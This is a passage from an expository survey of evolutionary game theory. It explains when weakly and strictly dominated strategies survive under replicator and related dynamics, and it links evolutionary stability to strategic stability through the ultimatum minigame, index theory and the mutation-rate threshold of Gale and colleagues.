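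The paths that end in $N$ are not a rare exception. For each $y$ below $2/3$, they start from values of $x$ above $\tfrac{27}{4}y^2(1-y)$. The area of that region is

$$\int_0^{2/3}\left[1 - \tfrac{27}{4}\,y^2(1-y)\right]dy = \frac13,$$

exactly a third of the square of possible starting points. This says nothing about where real populations start, but it rules out the idea that weakly dominated strategies survive only from specially chosen initial conditions.

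### What has to die out

Refusing must vanish if low offers persist, and Weibull proves that the same holds for weakly dominated strategies in general. Suppose that strategy $i$ weakly dominates strategy $k$, and that $i$ does strictly better than $k$ against an opposing strategy $h$. Then on every interior path, the share of $k$ tends to zero, or the share of $h$ does, or both. So $k$ can survive only if every opposing strategy against which it does strictly worse than $i$ dies out.

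To see why, let $c$ be the payoff advantage of $i$ over $k$ against $h$. The log ratio of $i$ to $k$ rises at a rate of at least $c$ times the share of $h$. If the integral of $h$'s share over all time is infinite, $k$ vanishes. If the integral is finite, the share of $h$ must tend to zero. Shares change at a limited speed, so each time $h$ returned to, say, 5 percent, it would add at least some fixed amount to the integral, and infinitely many returns would make the integral infinite.

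Weibull proves the result for the replicator dynamics within one population. For two populations, he allows somewhat more general dynamics, in which a strategy's growth rate is its payoff minus the population average, multiplied by a positive factor that may vary with the state. The dominating strategy may be mixed. If it is pure, the same reasoning applies to any payoff-monotone dynamics with continuous growth rates.

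In some games the result guarantees that the weakly dominated strategy dies out. Consider a single population whose members play one another using two strategies. Both strategies earn 1 against the first, but against the second, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0. The second strategy is weakly dominated, and it earns less than the first only against itself. Because it can't persist alongside the strategy that puts it at a disadvantage, it must die out. The decline is slow, taking about 103 units of time to go from a share of one half to 1 percent. With a constant payoff disadvantage of 1, the same decline would take less than 5.

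In other games a weakly dominated strategy survives on every interior path. The next table, adapted from another of Weibull's examples, gives the row player's payoff when members of a single population play each other.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strategy 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Strategy 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strategy 1 weakly dominates strategy 2 because it does better against strategy 3 and equally well against the others. Strategy 1 strictly dominates strategy 3, so the share of strategy 3 falls exponentially and the sum of that share over time is finite. The ratio of strategy 1 to strategy 2 therefore has a finite limit wherever the path starts. If each strategy begins with a third of the population, strategy 2's share rises to about 39 percent. Once strategy 3 is removed, strategies 1 and 2 earn the same payoffs, so iterated strict dominance removes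 neither. Admissibility applies to the original game, which includes strategy 3, so it excludes strategy 2.

### How the dynamics treat ties

The survival of weakly dominated strategies depends on a detail in the definition of payoff-monotone dynamics. The definition can require only that a higher payoff brings a higher growth rate, or it can also require equal payoffs to bring equal growth rates. Viossat (2015), in *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, gives an example that separates the two versions. It uses the two-strategy game above, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the shares, and the dynamics

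$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1x_2.$$

The first strategy earns more whenever both are present, so its higher growth rate satisfies the weaker requirement. But its growth rate is always higher by 1, even when the second strategy is so rare that the payoffs are almost equal. The second strategy, which is weakly dominated, therefore disappears exponentially, as if it were strictly dominated. A similar rule for responders in the minigame would eliminate refusing from every interior starting point.

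Such a rule must favor one of two strategies with equal payoffs. It is hard to see how people who respond only to payoffs could follow it, since tied payoffs don't show which strategy would do better if the opponents changed. The example also fails if we require the dynamics to be defined for every game and to change continuously with the payoffs. According to *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies*, the two definitions then coincide. A slight change in the payoffs could make either of two tied strategies better, so continuity forces their growth rates to be equal at the tie.

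### Dominance by mixtures

So far the dominating strategy in the strict case has been pure. The log-ratio argument extends to mixtures under the replicator dynamics. If a mixture with probabilities $p_i$ strictly dominates strategy $k$, the relevant quantity is

$$\sum_i p_i \ln x_i - \ln x_k.$$

The sum of the log shares, weighted by the mixture's probabilities, minus $\ln x_k$ rises at a rate equal to the mixture's payoff minus the payoff of $k$. This payoff difference again has a positive minimum. The weighted sum can't exceed zero because every share is at most 1, so $\ln x_k$ must fall without limit.

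For other payoff-monotone dynamics this step can fail, because it compares a weighted average of several growth rates with a single growth rate. Samuelson and Zhang therefore introduced a stronger condition, aggregate monotonicity. They defined a mixture's growth rate as the weighted average of its components' growth rates, and required mixtures with higher payoffs to have higher growth rates. They proved that all dynamics meeting this condition eliminate every strategy removed by iterated strict dominance, even when the dominating strategy is a mixture.

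Samuelson and Zhang showed that in two-player games, aggregate monotonicity yields the replicator dynamics, except that each population's speed of adjustment may vary with the state. The relative speeds can still affect whether weakly dominated strategies survive. If proposers in the minigame adjust at a constant $r$ times the speed of responders, the conserved quantity becomes $[y^2(1-y)]^r/x$. Refusing then survives from more starting points when proposers give up on low offers quickly. The starting points that lead to $N$ fill about 42 percent of the square when proposers adjust twice as fast as responders, and about 24 percent when responders adjust twice as fast as proposers.

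Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found a weaker condition, convex monotonicity, that is still enough to remove strictly dominated pure strategies. It requires only that if a mixed strategy earns more than a pure strategy, it also has a higher growth rate. Dynamics that apply an increasing function to payoffs satisfy this condition if and only if the function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight. Some models of imitation also satisfy it.

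A numerical version of a construction by Viossat shows that selection can favor a strictly dominated strategy when growth rates are not a convex function of payoffs. The top strategy earns 1 against L and 9 against R, the bottom strategy earns 9 against L and 1 against R, and the middle strategy earns 4.5 against both. An even mixture of top and bottom always earns 5, so it strictly dominates the middle strategy. Suppose growth rates depend on the square root of the payoff and the opponents spend equal time on L and R. Before we subtract the population average, top and bottom each grow at an average rate of $(1+3)/2 = 2$, while the middle strategy grows at $\sqrt{4.5}$, or about 2.12, so the middle strategy takes over the population. *Evolutionary dynamics and dominated strategies* compares this with attitudes to risk, since a person whose utility is concave may prefer a sure 4.5 to an even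 chance of 1 or 9.

In this example the opponents' alternation is imposed from outside, but Hofbauer and Weibull produced it within a game. They added a fourth strategy to a form of rock-paper-scissors in which an even mixture of the first three strictly dominates the fourth. When almost everyone plays the same one of those three, most encounters are ties, and the fourth strategy earns slightly more than the tie payoff. For any smooth increasing function that isn't convex, Hofbauer and Weibull could choose the payoffs so that the population keeps cycling past the three strategies and the fourth survives from a large set of starting points. Convex monotonicity is therefore essentially necessary for the elimination result among dynamics in which growth rates depend only on current payoffs.

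Discrete generations can have the same effect. Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer showed in 1992 that the discrete-time replicator dynamics may fail to remove a strategy that only a mixture dominates. Suppose each strategy's numbers are multiplied every period by its payoff plus a background fitness $C$, which is the same for all strategies. Over one period of L and one of R, top and bottom each multiply by $(C+1)(C+9)$ and the middle strategy by $(C+4.5)^2$. The middle strategy grows more than the other two whenever $C$ is below 11.25. With a larger $C$, each period changes the shares less, so the process is closer to continuous time, and the middle strategy dies out. Antonio Cabrales and Joel Sobel proved in the same year that small enough steps restore the elimination result in general.

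Under payoff-monotone dynamics, none of these exceptions affects a pure strategy that is strictly dominated by another pure strategy. Even such strategies can survive in some later learning models that are not payoff-monotone.

### Rationalizability and Nash equilibrium, but few refinements

Samuelson and Zhang concluded that evolution supports rationalizability and Nash equilibrium but gives little support to refinements of Nash equilibrium. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that gives weight only to the opponent's rationalizable strategies. In two-player games, the rationalizable strategies are exactly those that survive iterated strict deletion. Populations following the replicator dynamics therefore end up using only strategies that players could justify by reasoning about one another's rationality, although no member reasons this way.

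Support for rationalizability is more robust than support for Nash equilibrium because it doesn't depend on convergence. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Both strategies of both players are rationalizable, so iterated deletion removes nothing. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time, and Weibull shows that paths of the replicator dynamics circle this point without approaching it.

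Convergence alone does not justify refinements such as admissibility and subgame perfection. The paths that lead to $N$ converge to Nash equilibria, but the limits generally include responders who would refuse low offers. Gale and colleagues trace the first simple examples of this kind to work by Samuelson from 1988 onwards, by Binmore in 1990, and by Samuelson and Zhang. They took these examples to show that deleting weakly dominated strategies is at best dubious in an evolutionary setting.

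One objection is that refusers survive in these models only because low offers head towards extinction, which removes the selection pressure against refusing. On the path that starts with 90 percent high offers and 30 percent accepters, only about one offer in ten billion is still low after 20 units of time. In a real population, some offers would probably stay low because a few proposers experiment, make mistakes or have just arrived. If one offer in a hundred stayed low indefinitely, the share of accepters on this path would pass two-thirds after roughly 140 further units. Low offers would then become profitable, and the population would move to $S$.

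Tiny shares also make some of the positive results less realistic than they look. Suppose responders receive a bonus of 0.01 for accepting a high offer, which makes accepting strictly dominant. Starting from the same point, the share of accepters passes two-thirds after about 144 units of time, and the population eventually reaches $S$. In the meantime, the share of low offers falls below one in $10^{33}$, and it recovers only because the equations allow a share far smaller than a single person. In any actual population, low offers would have disappeared long before. If no new ones arrived, proposers would keep making high offers to responders who would accept low ones.

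Both calculations suggest the need for a model in which every strategy keeps reappearing. Gale and colleagues accepted this part of the objection and found that refusing can survive a steady inflow of mutants if responders are sufficiently noisier than proposers.

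## 1991 to 2003: results linking evolutionary stability to strategic stability

While some theorists were showing that refusing can survive selection, others were finding evolutionary grounds for strategic stability. They asked which states, or sets of states, a population would keep to after a small disturbance, rather than where a given path ends. Sets with this property often contain a strategically stable set.

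### Evolutionary stability with trembles

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the original test of evolutionary stability in 1973. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if the incumbents who use it earn more than any sufficiently small group of mutants who use something else. In the ultimatum minigame, $S$ is evolutionarily stable because every deviation from it lowers the deviator's payoff, but no point of $N$ is, because when all offers are high, responders can switch between accepting and refusing low offers without changing their payoff.

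Such ties also leave many games with no evolutionarily stable strategy, because a mutant that differs only at a point play never reaches does as well as the incumbent. *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable* (Norman, 2018) describes Selten's remedy, which was to perturb the game so that play reaches every decision point. A limit evolutionarily stable strategy is the limit of strategies that are evolutionarily stable in perturbed games, as the perturbations vanish.

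In another 1991 paper, Samuelson proved that limit evolutionarily stable strategies are never weakly dominated. If every strategy in the perturbed game has a small minimum share, this holds for the same reason as for stable sets. Weak dominance becomes strict, so the dominated strategy keeps only its minimum share, which goes to zero in the limit. But the result depends mostly on the trembles. Even if only one offer in a thousand is low, the test allows as much time as necessary for the accepters' tiny advantage to take effect.

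### Entrants who are satisfied with their entry

Swinkels (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants*, restricted the mutants rather than perturbing the game. A mutant strategy that upsets a candidate may itself be very unstable, or may differ from the candidate only in irrelevant ways. Swinkels therefore considered only small groups of entrants who play a best reply to the post-entry population.

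Let $s$ be the state of the population before entry, $s'$ the entrants' strategies and $\varepsilon$ their share. A closed set $\Theta$ of Nash equilibria passes the test if, for every $s$ in $\Theta$ and every small enough $\varepsilon$,

$$s' \in B\big((1-\varepsilon)s+\varepsilon s'\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (1-\varepsilon)s+\varepsilon s' \in \Theta,$$

where $B$ denotes the best replies. An equilibrium evolutionarily stable set is a minimal nonempty set that passes.

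In the minigame, suppose all offers are high and half of the responders accept low ones. Entrants who make high offers and accept low ones then join, making up 1 percent of each population. The share of responders who accept low offers rises to 50.5 percent. High offers are still best for proposers, and accepting low offers is as good as refusing them, so the entrants have no better strategy. A set that passes the test must therefore include this new state. Repeating the argument shows that it must also include every state of $N$ from there up to the endpoint, where two-thirds accept.

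At the endpoint, entrants can make low offers and accept them. If they make up 1 percent of the population, the share of accepters rises to $0.99 \times 2/3 + 0.01 = 0.67$. A low offer then earns 2.01, against 2 for a high one, and accepting is strictly better than rejecting because some offers are low. These entrants are also satisfied, and they move the population out of $N$. So no part of $N$ can pass the test, while $S$ passes on its own.

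van Veelen (2012), in *Robustness against indirect invasions*, later studied this kind of two-step exit in general. Neutral mutants, who have no advantage themselves, can open the door to others who do.

Swinkels's sets meet several of Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements. They depend only on the reduced normal form and survive the iterated removal of weakly dominated strategies.

### Why a robust set contains a stable one

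A companion paper, *Evolution and Strategic Stability* (Swinkels 1992), proved a direct link to strategic stability. It uses "perfect" entrants, whose strategies remain best replies when players tremble in some particular way. A set $M$ is uniformly robust to perfect entrants if such entrants can't move the population from $M$ to a nearby state outside it.

The proof also requires the shape of $M$ to allow a continuous map $R$ from the whole state space into a neighborhood of $M$. The map must leave states in that neighborhood fixed, move any other state in a straight line towards some state in $M$, and never send a state outside $M$ into $M$. Such a map exists for convex sets, such as points and line segments, but not for a ring, because no continuous map can send the disc inside the ring into a ring-shaped neighborhood while leaving the states in that neighborhood fixed.

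Norman adapts Swinkels's argument to games with infinitely many strategies. Its main steps are these:

1. Take any slightly disturbed game of the kind that defines stable sets. A fixed-point theorem supplies a combination of strategies $\sigma$ that is approximately a best reply, in that game, to the state $R(\sigma)$.
2. $R(\sigma)$ lies on the line between $\sigma$ and some state $\mu$ in $M$. It is therefore the state that results when entrants playing $\sigma$ join a population at $\mu$, and these entrants are approximately satisfied.
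3. As the disturbances shrink to zero, $\sigma$ approaches a perfect entrant. Since $M$ is robust, $R(\sigma)$ must then lie in $M$, and so must $\sigma$, because $R$ sends no outside state into $M$.
4. For small disturbances, $\sigma$ is thus close enough to $M$ for $R$ to leave it in place. It is a best reply to itself, which makes it an equilibrium of the disturbed game.

Every slightly disturbed game therefore has an equilibrium near $M$, so $M$ contains a stable set. The theorem does not imply that $M$ itself is stable, or even that all its members are equilibria. For instance, the set of all strategies is robust to perfect entrants because the population cannot leave it.

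Norman applies the theorem to the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players care only about their long-run average payoff. In "perfect tit-for-tat", a player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round. The set of strategies that play this way, including after deviations, is robust to perfect entrants and so contains a stable set. The set of strategies that always defect does not contain a stable set, because a patient player loses nothing by trying to cooperate and returning to defection if the other doesn't respond, and in some disturbed games the other player responds by mistake just often enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Norman claims admissibility only for the stable subset, not for the whole robust set.

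### Objections to the restriction on entrants

Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, point out that Swinkels's condition requires some rationality from the mutants. Biological mutations, however, occur without regard to payoffs, and people who experiment often make bad choices. Hauk and Hurkens also note that no known dynamics has equilibrium evolutionarily stable sets as its dynamically stable sets. Some games have no such sets, including some generic games, which are games whose payoffs have no special coincidences.

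The exit from $N$ depends on the restriction on entrants. At the endpoint, low offers are worthwhile only because new accepters arrive with them. If the 1 percent who enter make low offers but refuse to accept them, the share of accepters falls to 66 percent. A low offer then earns 1.98, and the entrants do worse than the incumbents. Swinkels's condition ignores these entrants because they aren't satisfied, but they might enter a real population as often as the others.

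The earlier steps along $N$ are no more certain. When all offers are high, entrants who refuse are just as satisfied as entrants who accept, but those who refuse move the population away from the endpoint. The condition shows that satisfied entrants could lead the population out of $N$, but not how likely they are to do so.

### From entry conditions to dynamics

Theorems about explicit dynamics don't require a choice of which entrants to allow. In *Adjustment Dynamics and Rational Play in Games*, Swinkels (1993) considered a broad class of dynamics that includes the replicator dynamics, simple models of imitation and some simple learning rules. According to Norman, Swinkels showed that if a set is asymptotically stable under such dynamics and meets a topological condition, it contains a hyperstable set.

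Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, noted that under aggregate monotone dynamics virtually the only asymptotically stable states are strict equilibria, in which any deviation by one player lowers that player's payoff. They therefore studied faces, the sets of states in which each population uses only certain pure strategies. In the published version, *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*, Ritzberger and Weibull (1995) considered a wider class of dynamics, in which strategies become more common if they earn more than their population's average and less common if they earn less. They showed that a face is asymptotically stable under every dynamics in this class if and only if, against every state in the face, each strategy outside it earns less than its population's average. Every such face contains a strategically stable set.

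In the minigame, only $S$ and the entire square of states meet this condition. The edge where all offers are high, which contains $N$, fails because low offers earn more once more than two-thirds of responders accept. The edge where everyone accepts also fails, because refusing ties with accepting when all offers are high. The entire square contains $S$, as the theorem requires, but also every state in which responders refuse.

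Ritzberger and Weibull stated in their 1995 paper that every essential set of equilibria contains a hyperstable set, but Hauk and Hurkens found a counterexample. A set of equilibria is essential if, after any small change in the payoffs, the game still has an equilibrium near the set. The result about strategically stable sets is unaffected, because a small disturbance to strategies has the same effect as a small change in payoffs.

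### The index and the Euler characteristic

In *From evolutionary to strategic stability* (2000, journal version 2003), Demichelis and Ritzberger proved that the index of a potentially stable component must equal its Euler characteristic. A component is potentially stable if it is asymptotically stable under at least one dynamics from a broad class.

The index counts equilibria with signs. *The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) explains it with a smooth function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself, whose fixed points are where its graph meets the diagonal. A fixed point counts as $+1$ if the graph crosses from above the diagonal to below, and as $-1$ if it crosses from below to above. Since the graph can't start below the diagonal or end above it, the sum is always $+1$. The same holds for games, where the Nash equilibria are the fixed points of the best replies. The index of a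 component is the sum of the indices of the equilibria that appear near it after a small generic change in payoffs.

The Euler characteristic describes a component's shape. For a shape made of corners, edges and flat faces, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A point has Euler characteristic 1, and so does a line segment, which has two corners and one edge. A closed loop has 0. The surface of a ball has 2, which we can check by counting on a tetrahedron ($4 - 6 + 4 = 2$).

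The theorem, as McLennan states it, covers dynamics that never move a player's strategy in a direction that lowers that player's payoff, given what the others currently do, and whose rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. The replicator dynamics violate the second condition because they can also rest where a better strategy exists but nobody uses it. Demichelis and Ritzberger showed that these extra rest points disappear after adding a tiny amount of the dynamics George Brown and John von Neumann introduced in 1950, in which people can adopt better strategies that nobody yet uses. The theorem therefore applies to the replicator dynamics too.

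The proof has two steps. First, if a component attracts all nearby paths, the flow carries a neighborhood of the component into itself. We can gradually deform this motion into one that squeezes the neighborhood onto the component without changing the signed count of rest points (the index), so the index must equal the component's Euler characteristic. *On the index and asymptotic stability of dynamics* (de Michelis, 2000) gives this necessary condition for flows in general. Second, we can gradually turn any dynamics in the class into a standard one derived from Nash's existence proof, without creating new rest points on the way. All these dynamics therefore give a component the same index, which is also its index under best replies.

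If this common number isn't zero, the component contains a strategically stable set, because a small disturbance can't change the signed count of nearby equilibria and so some equilibrium must remain. Norman and McLennan note that this holds even under Mertens's stricter definition of stability. If the number is zero, a slight change to the dynamics can remove every rest point near the component, so its asymptotic stability is fragile.

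### How the minigame fits both sets of results

$S$ is a strict equilibrium, so its index is $+1$. The indices sum to $+1$, so the index of $N$ is 0. We can check this by giving responders who plan to refuse low offers a bonus of 0.01 when the offer is high. Two equilibria then appear near $N$. In the first, which is strict and has index $+1$, all offers are high and all responders plan to refuse low ones. In the second, 99 percent of offers are high and two-thirds of responders accept low ones. Its index is $-1$, so the two indices sum to 0. If the bonus goes instead to responders who plan to accept low offers, no equilibrium remains near $N$, and the sum is again 0.

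But $N$ is a line segment, so its Euler characteristic is 1. It therefore can't be asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics or any other dynamics the theorem covers.

Refusers can still survive because the instability comes from one end of the segment. Suppose 1 percent of offers are low. Under the replicator dynamics, a population in which half of the responders accept returns to $N$, but one in which 66 percent accept moves to $S$. The dividing line is at about 63 percent and approaches two-thirds as low offers become rarer. Every state of $N$ below the endpoint is Lyapunov stable, but the component as a whole is unstable because some arbitrarily small disturbances near its endpoint lead to $S$. The index doesn't distinguish the endpoint from the other states because it assigns one number to the whole component.

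A component can also pass the index test and still contain weakly dominated strategies. This happens in the two-row game used earlier to compare definitions of stable sets.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The equilibria, in which the column player uses L and the row player uses the dominated strategy B at most half the time, form a single segment. As the only component, it has index 1, which matches its Euler characteristic. Let $p$ be the share of T in the row population and $q$ the share of L in the column population. The replicator dynamics are

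$$\dot p = p(1-p)(1-q), \qquad \dot q = q(1-q)(2p-1),$$

and they keep the product $p(1-p)q$ constant. On every interior path, $q$ approaches 1, so $p(1-p)$ approaches this positive constant and $p$ stays below 1. B therefore survives on every interior path. If both populations start evenly divided, the constant is $1/8$, and about 15 percent of the row population still uses B in the limit.

Adding a little of Brown and von Neumann's dynamics makes the entire segment asymptotically stable, and B still survives. As the theorem requires, the segment contains a strategically stable set, which is the single point (T, L). The population approaches the segment but has no general tendency to approach that point.

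Hauk and Hurkens describe a 1997 proposal by Robert Wilson that separates these two questions. Wilson argued that admissibility shouldn't decide which component to select, although it may help choose among the equilibria inside an essential one. The dynamic theorems support the choice of component but provide much less support for applying admissibility within it.

### Where the two notions part

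In some games no component passes the index test, even though a strategically stable set always exists. McLennan discusses an example from the appendix to Kohlberg and Mertens's paper. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **M** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **R** | 1 | 0 | −2 |

For each player, L weakly dominates both M and R, so (L, L) is the only admissible profile. It is also the only stable set. The game has six equilibria in pure strategies, and mixtures join them into a closed loop. This loop is the only component of equilibria, so its index is 1, but its Euler characteristic is 0. Because these differ, no dynamics in Demichelis and Ritzberger's class makes the loop asymptotically stable. (L, L) cannot be asymptotically stable on its own either, because other equilibria lie arbitrarily close to it and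 are also rest points of the dynamics.

The two notions can also disagree when no strategy is dominated. Demichelis, Vermeulen and Balkenborg (2010), in *Where strategic and evolutionary stability depart*, studied minimal diversity games, in which everyone gets 0 if all players choose the same option and 1 otherwise. With three players and two options, in one equilibrium each player chooses either option with equal probability, so everyone gets 1 three-quarters of the time. In every other equilibrium, one player always chooses the first option, another always chooses the second, and the third may do anything, so everyone always gets 1. These other equilibria form a loop of six edges.

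Under the replicator dynamics the common payoff never falls, so the loop attracts nearby paths, while small disturbances push the population away from the random equilibrium. The loop is the only dynamically stable component. The random equilibrium is nevertheless strategically stable, because it has index $+1$ and so survives small changes to the game. The loop's index and Euler characteristic are both 0. McLennan reports that the loop contains a stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's original sense, but that Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen proved it isn't stable in Mertens's sense.

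Hauk and Hurkens found a disagreement in the opposite direction, in which an evolutionary criterion rejects outcomes that strategic stability allows. They studied games in which player 1 can take a sure payoff or enter a further game with player 2, where exactly one equilibrium gives player 1 more than the sure payoff. Forward induction is the argument that entering reveals an intention to play that equilibrium, so player 2 should respond accordingly and player 1 should enter. Their discussion includes this example from Eric van Damme (1989):

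| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Enter, then T** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Enter, then B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Forward induction selects T and L, but staying out is also strategically stable, because every pattern of mistakes has an equilibrium close to it. If player 1 sometimes enters by mistake and plays T in more than two-thirds of those entries, player 2 can play C twice as often as L. B then earns 2, the same as staying out, so player 1 is willing to enter deliberately with B just often enough to lower T's share of all entries to two-thirds, where player 2 is indifferent between L and C. If T's share of the mistaken entries is below two-thirds, player 2 instead plays L twice as often as C, and player 1 deliberately enters with T.

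Swinkels's test rejects staying out. When player 2's population uses L two-thirds of the time and C otherwise, a small group that plays T and L is satisfied with its entry and moves the population away from staying out. Hauk and Hurkens proved a more general result for generic two-player games of this form. If the preferred equilibrium passes Swinkels's test, and every best reply to player 1's part of it gives player 1 more than the sure payoff, then it is the only set that passes. None of the strategic stability concepts they considered, including Mertens's, always selects it.

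They were cautious about concluding that learning would have the same effect, because forward induction assumes that every deviation is part of an equilibrium, and Swinkels's condition makes the same assumption about entrants. When the preferred equilibrium is strict, many dynamics lead to it. When it is in mixed strategies, the outcome seems to depend on the details of the dynamics.

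## 1990 to 1999: steady mutation and the survival of weakly dominated strategies

Tests of evolutionary stability check whether a population returns to its original state after a single disturbance. Real populations are disturbed all the time, because people experiment, make mistakes and are replaced by newcomers. Game theorists call the steady inflow of strategies that results mutation, whatever its cause. At first sight, mutation should eliminate weakly dominated strategies such as refusing low offers in the ultimatum minigame, because some low offers would always remain and refusers would earn less than those who accept them.

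That argument is sound if only proposers mutate, but responders also mutate, and some of the new responders refuse low offers. Samuelson and Zhang found in 1992 that adding mutation need not eliminate weakly dominated strategies. Gale and colleagues then worked out exactly when mutation eliminates them in the minigame.

### Mutation as pressure and as drift

Gale and colleagues traced mutation to a specific mistake. Their agents play many different games and have little attention to spare for each, so an agent who is revising a strategy sometimes confuses one game with another and learns a strategy suited to the wrong one. In the minigame, they assumed that the confused agents in each population divide evenly between the two strategies. If $\delta_P$ and $\delta_R$ are the rates at which proposers and responders make this mistake, the equations become

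$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2-3y) + \delta_P\left(\tfrac12 - x\right), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)(1-x) + \delta_R\left(\tfrac12 - y\right).$$

As before, $x$ is the share of high offers and $y$ is the share of responders who accept low ones. The new terms pull each population towards an even split. The same equations describe a population in which untrained newcomers replace departing members. If existing members make the mistakes instead, the selection terms shrink slightly, but this makes no difference in the limit as the mutation rates go to zero.

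Suppose that nearly all offers are high and that fewer than two-thirds of responders accept low ones. Mutation then adds low offers at a rate of about $\delta_P/2$, while selection shrinks their share at a rate of $2-3y$. The share of low offers soon settles near the level at which the two balance:

$$1-x \approx \frac{\delta_P}{2(2-3y)}.$$

If half of the responders accept, this share is about $\delta_P$. The advantage of accepting over refusing equals the share of low offers, so selection against refusing is about as weak as mutation among proposers. Drift among responders is proportional to their own mutation rate. Reducing both rates tenfold therefore weakens both forces tenfold and leaves their balance unchanged, so the outcome depends on the ratio of the two rates even as both approach zero.

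### The threshold at 5.8

Substituting the share of low offers into the equation for responders gives their slow movement along $N$, the segment of equilibria in which all offers are high:

$$\dot{y} \approx \frac{\delta_P}{2}\left[\frac{y(1-y)}{2-3y} - \phi\,(2y-1)\right], \qquad \phi = \frac{\delta_R}{\delta_P}.$$

The first term in the brackets is the selection pressure towards accepting. The second is the drift back towards one half, which is stronger when responders are noisier than proposers. The factor in front affects only the speed. The next table compares the two terms at several points along $N$.

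| Share who accept | Pressure to accept | Drift back, $\phi = 1$ | Drift back, $\phi = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 1.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 65% | 4.55 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

When the two populations are equally noisy, the pressure to accept is stronger than drift everywhere. The share of accepters rises past two-thirds, low offers become profitable, and the population moves to $S$, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. When responders are ten times as noisy, drift is stronger when 55 or 60 percent of responders are accepters, but weaker at 50 and 65 percent. The population therefore has two resting points. After a small disturbance, it returns to the one between 50 and 55 percent but moves away from the one between 60 and 65 percent.

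Setting the brackets to zero gives the equation that Gale and colleagues derived for these rest points:

$$\phi = \frac{y(1-y)}{(2-3y)(2y-1)}.$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as $y$ approaches one half or two-thirds. Between these values, it has a minimum of $3+2\sqrt2 \approx 5.8$ at $y = 2-\sqrt2 \approx 0.586$. If $\phi$ is below this minimum, the equation has no solution in this range, and only $S$ attracts the population in the limit. If $\phi$ is above it, there are two solutions. The lower one is asymptotically stable, and the higher one is a saddle, which attracts paths from some directions and repels them in others. At $\phi = 10$, the solutions are about 0.53 and 0.64.

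At the lower of these points, 47 percent of responders would refuse a low offer. With $\delta_P = 0.001$ and $\delta_R = 0.01$, about one offer in 800 is low, and about one encounter in 1,700 ends in a refusal. Dividing both mutation rates by ten makes refusals ten times rarer, but the share of responders who would refuse stays at 47 percent.

$S$ remains stable on both sides of the threshold because any deviation from it lowers a player's payoff, so rare mutation moves the population only slightly away. When $\phi$ exceeds 5.8, the outcome therefore depends on the starting point. Without mutation, a third of all starting points led to $N$. With mutation, paths that reach $N$ below the saddle move along $N$ to the other stable point, and the few that reach it higher up go on to $S$. In the limit of rare mutation, this other stable point attracts about 33.2 percent of starting points at $\phi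 = 10$ and about 32 percent just above the threshold. So when drift is strong enough to create the second attractor, nearly all the starting points that led to high offers under selection alone still do.

Even below the threshold, a population may take a long time to leave $N$. If both mutation rates are 0.001, the share of accepters takes roughly 400 units of time to rise from one half to two-thirds, and reducing both rates tenfold makes the rise take about ten times as long. Gale and colleagues noted that paths to $S$ can first approach $N$. An observer who stopped watching then could not easily tell whether the population would stay there.

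### Why responders might be noisier

A ratio of 5.8 is large, and nothing in the story about confused agents makes responders more easily confused than proposers. Gale and colleagues argued that the difference comes from what is at stake. People take more care to identify a game correctly when a mistake would be expensive. They modeled this with the noise level

$$\delta_k = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha + \Delta_k},$$

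where $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the highest and lowest expected payoffs available to population $k$. Noise has its maximum, $\beta$, when nothing is at stake, and falls to half of that when the stakes equal $\alpha$.

Near $N$, a responder has almost nothing at stake because low offers are so rare. A proposer who makes a low offer loses $2-3y$ on average, or 0.5 when half of the responders accept. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, responders are then about 50 times as noisy as proposers, and the second attractor lies at $y \approx 0.505$. The near-tie in responders' payoffs thus both weakens selection against refusing and strengthens the drift that keeps refusers in the population. At $S$, however, both sides have a payoff of 1 at stake and are equally noisy.

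Gale and colleagues proved that the second attractor exists if $\alpha$ is small enough and $\beta$ is close to zero. Substituting the noise formula into the equation for the rest points shows that $\alpha$ must be below about 0.06 if both populations otherwise adjust at the same speed. Noise must then fall to half its maximum by the time the stakes reach only 3 percent of the payoff from a high offer. People may be this sensitive to small stakes, but this doesn't follow from the general idea that they take more care over important choices.

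Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, found unequal mutation rates more reasonable for social learning than for genetic inheritance. People have less reason to keep what they have learned if little depends on it, whereas genes have no comparable way to adjust their mutation rates. They added that assuming unequal rates makes the agents more sophisticated than assuming equal ones.

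Refusing survives in the model of Gale and colleagues because costly mistakes are less likely and responders adjust gradually. The first assumption is not enough by itself. Roger Myerson used a similar one in 1978 to define proper equilibrium, a refinement of Selten's perfect equilibrium. Proper equilibrium still selects $S$ because it assumes rational responders.

### Payoffs, mutants and smooth adjustment

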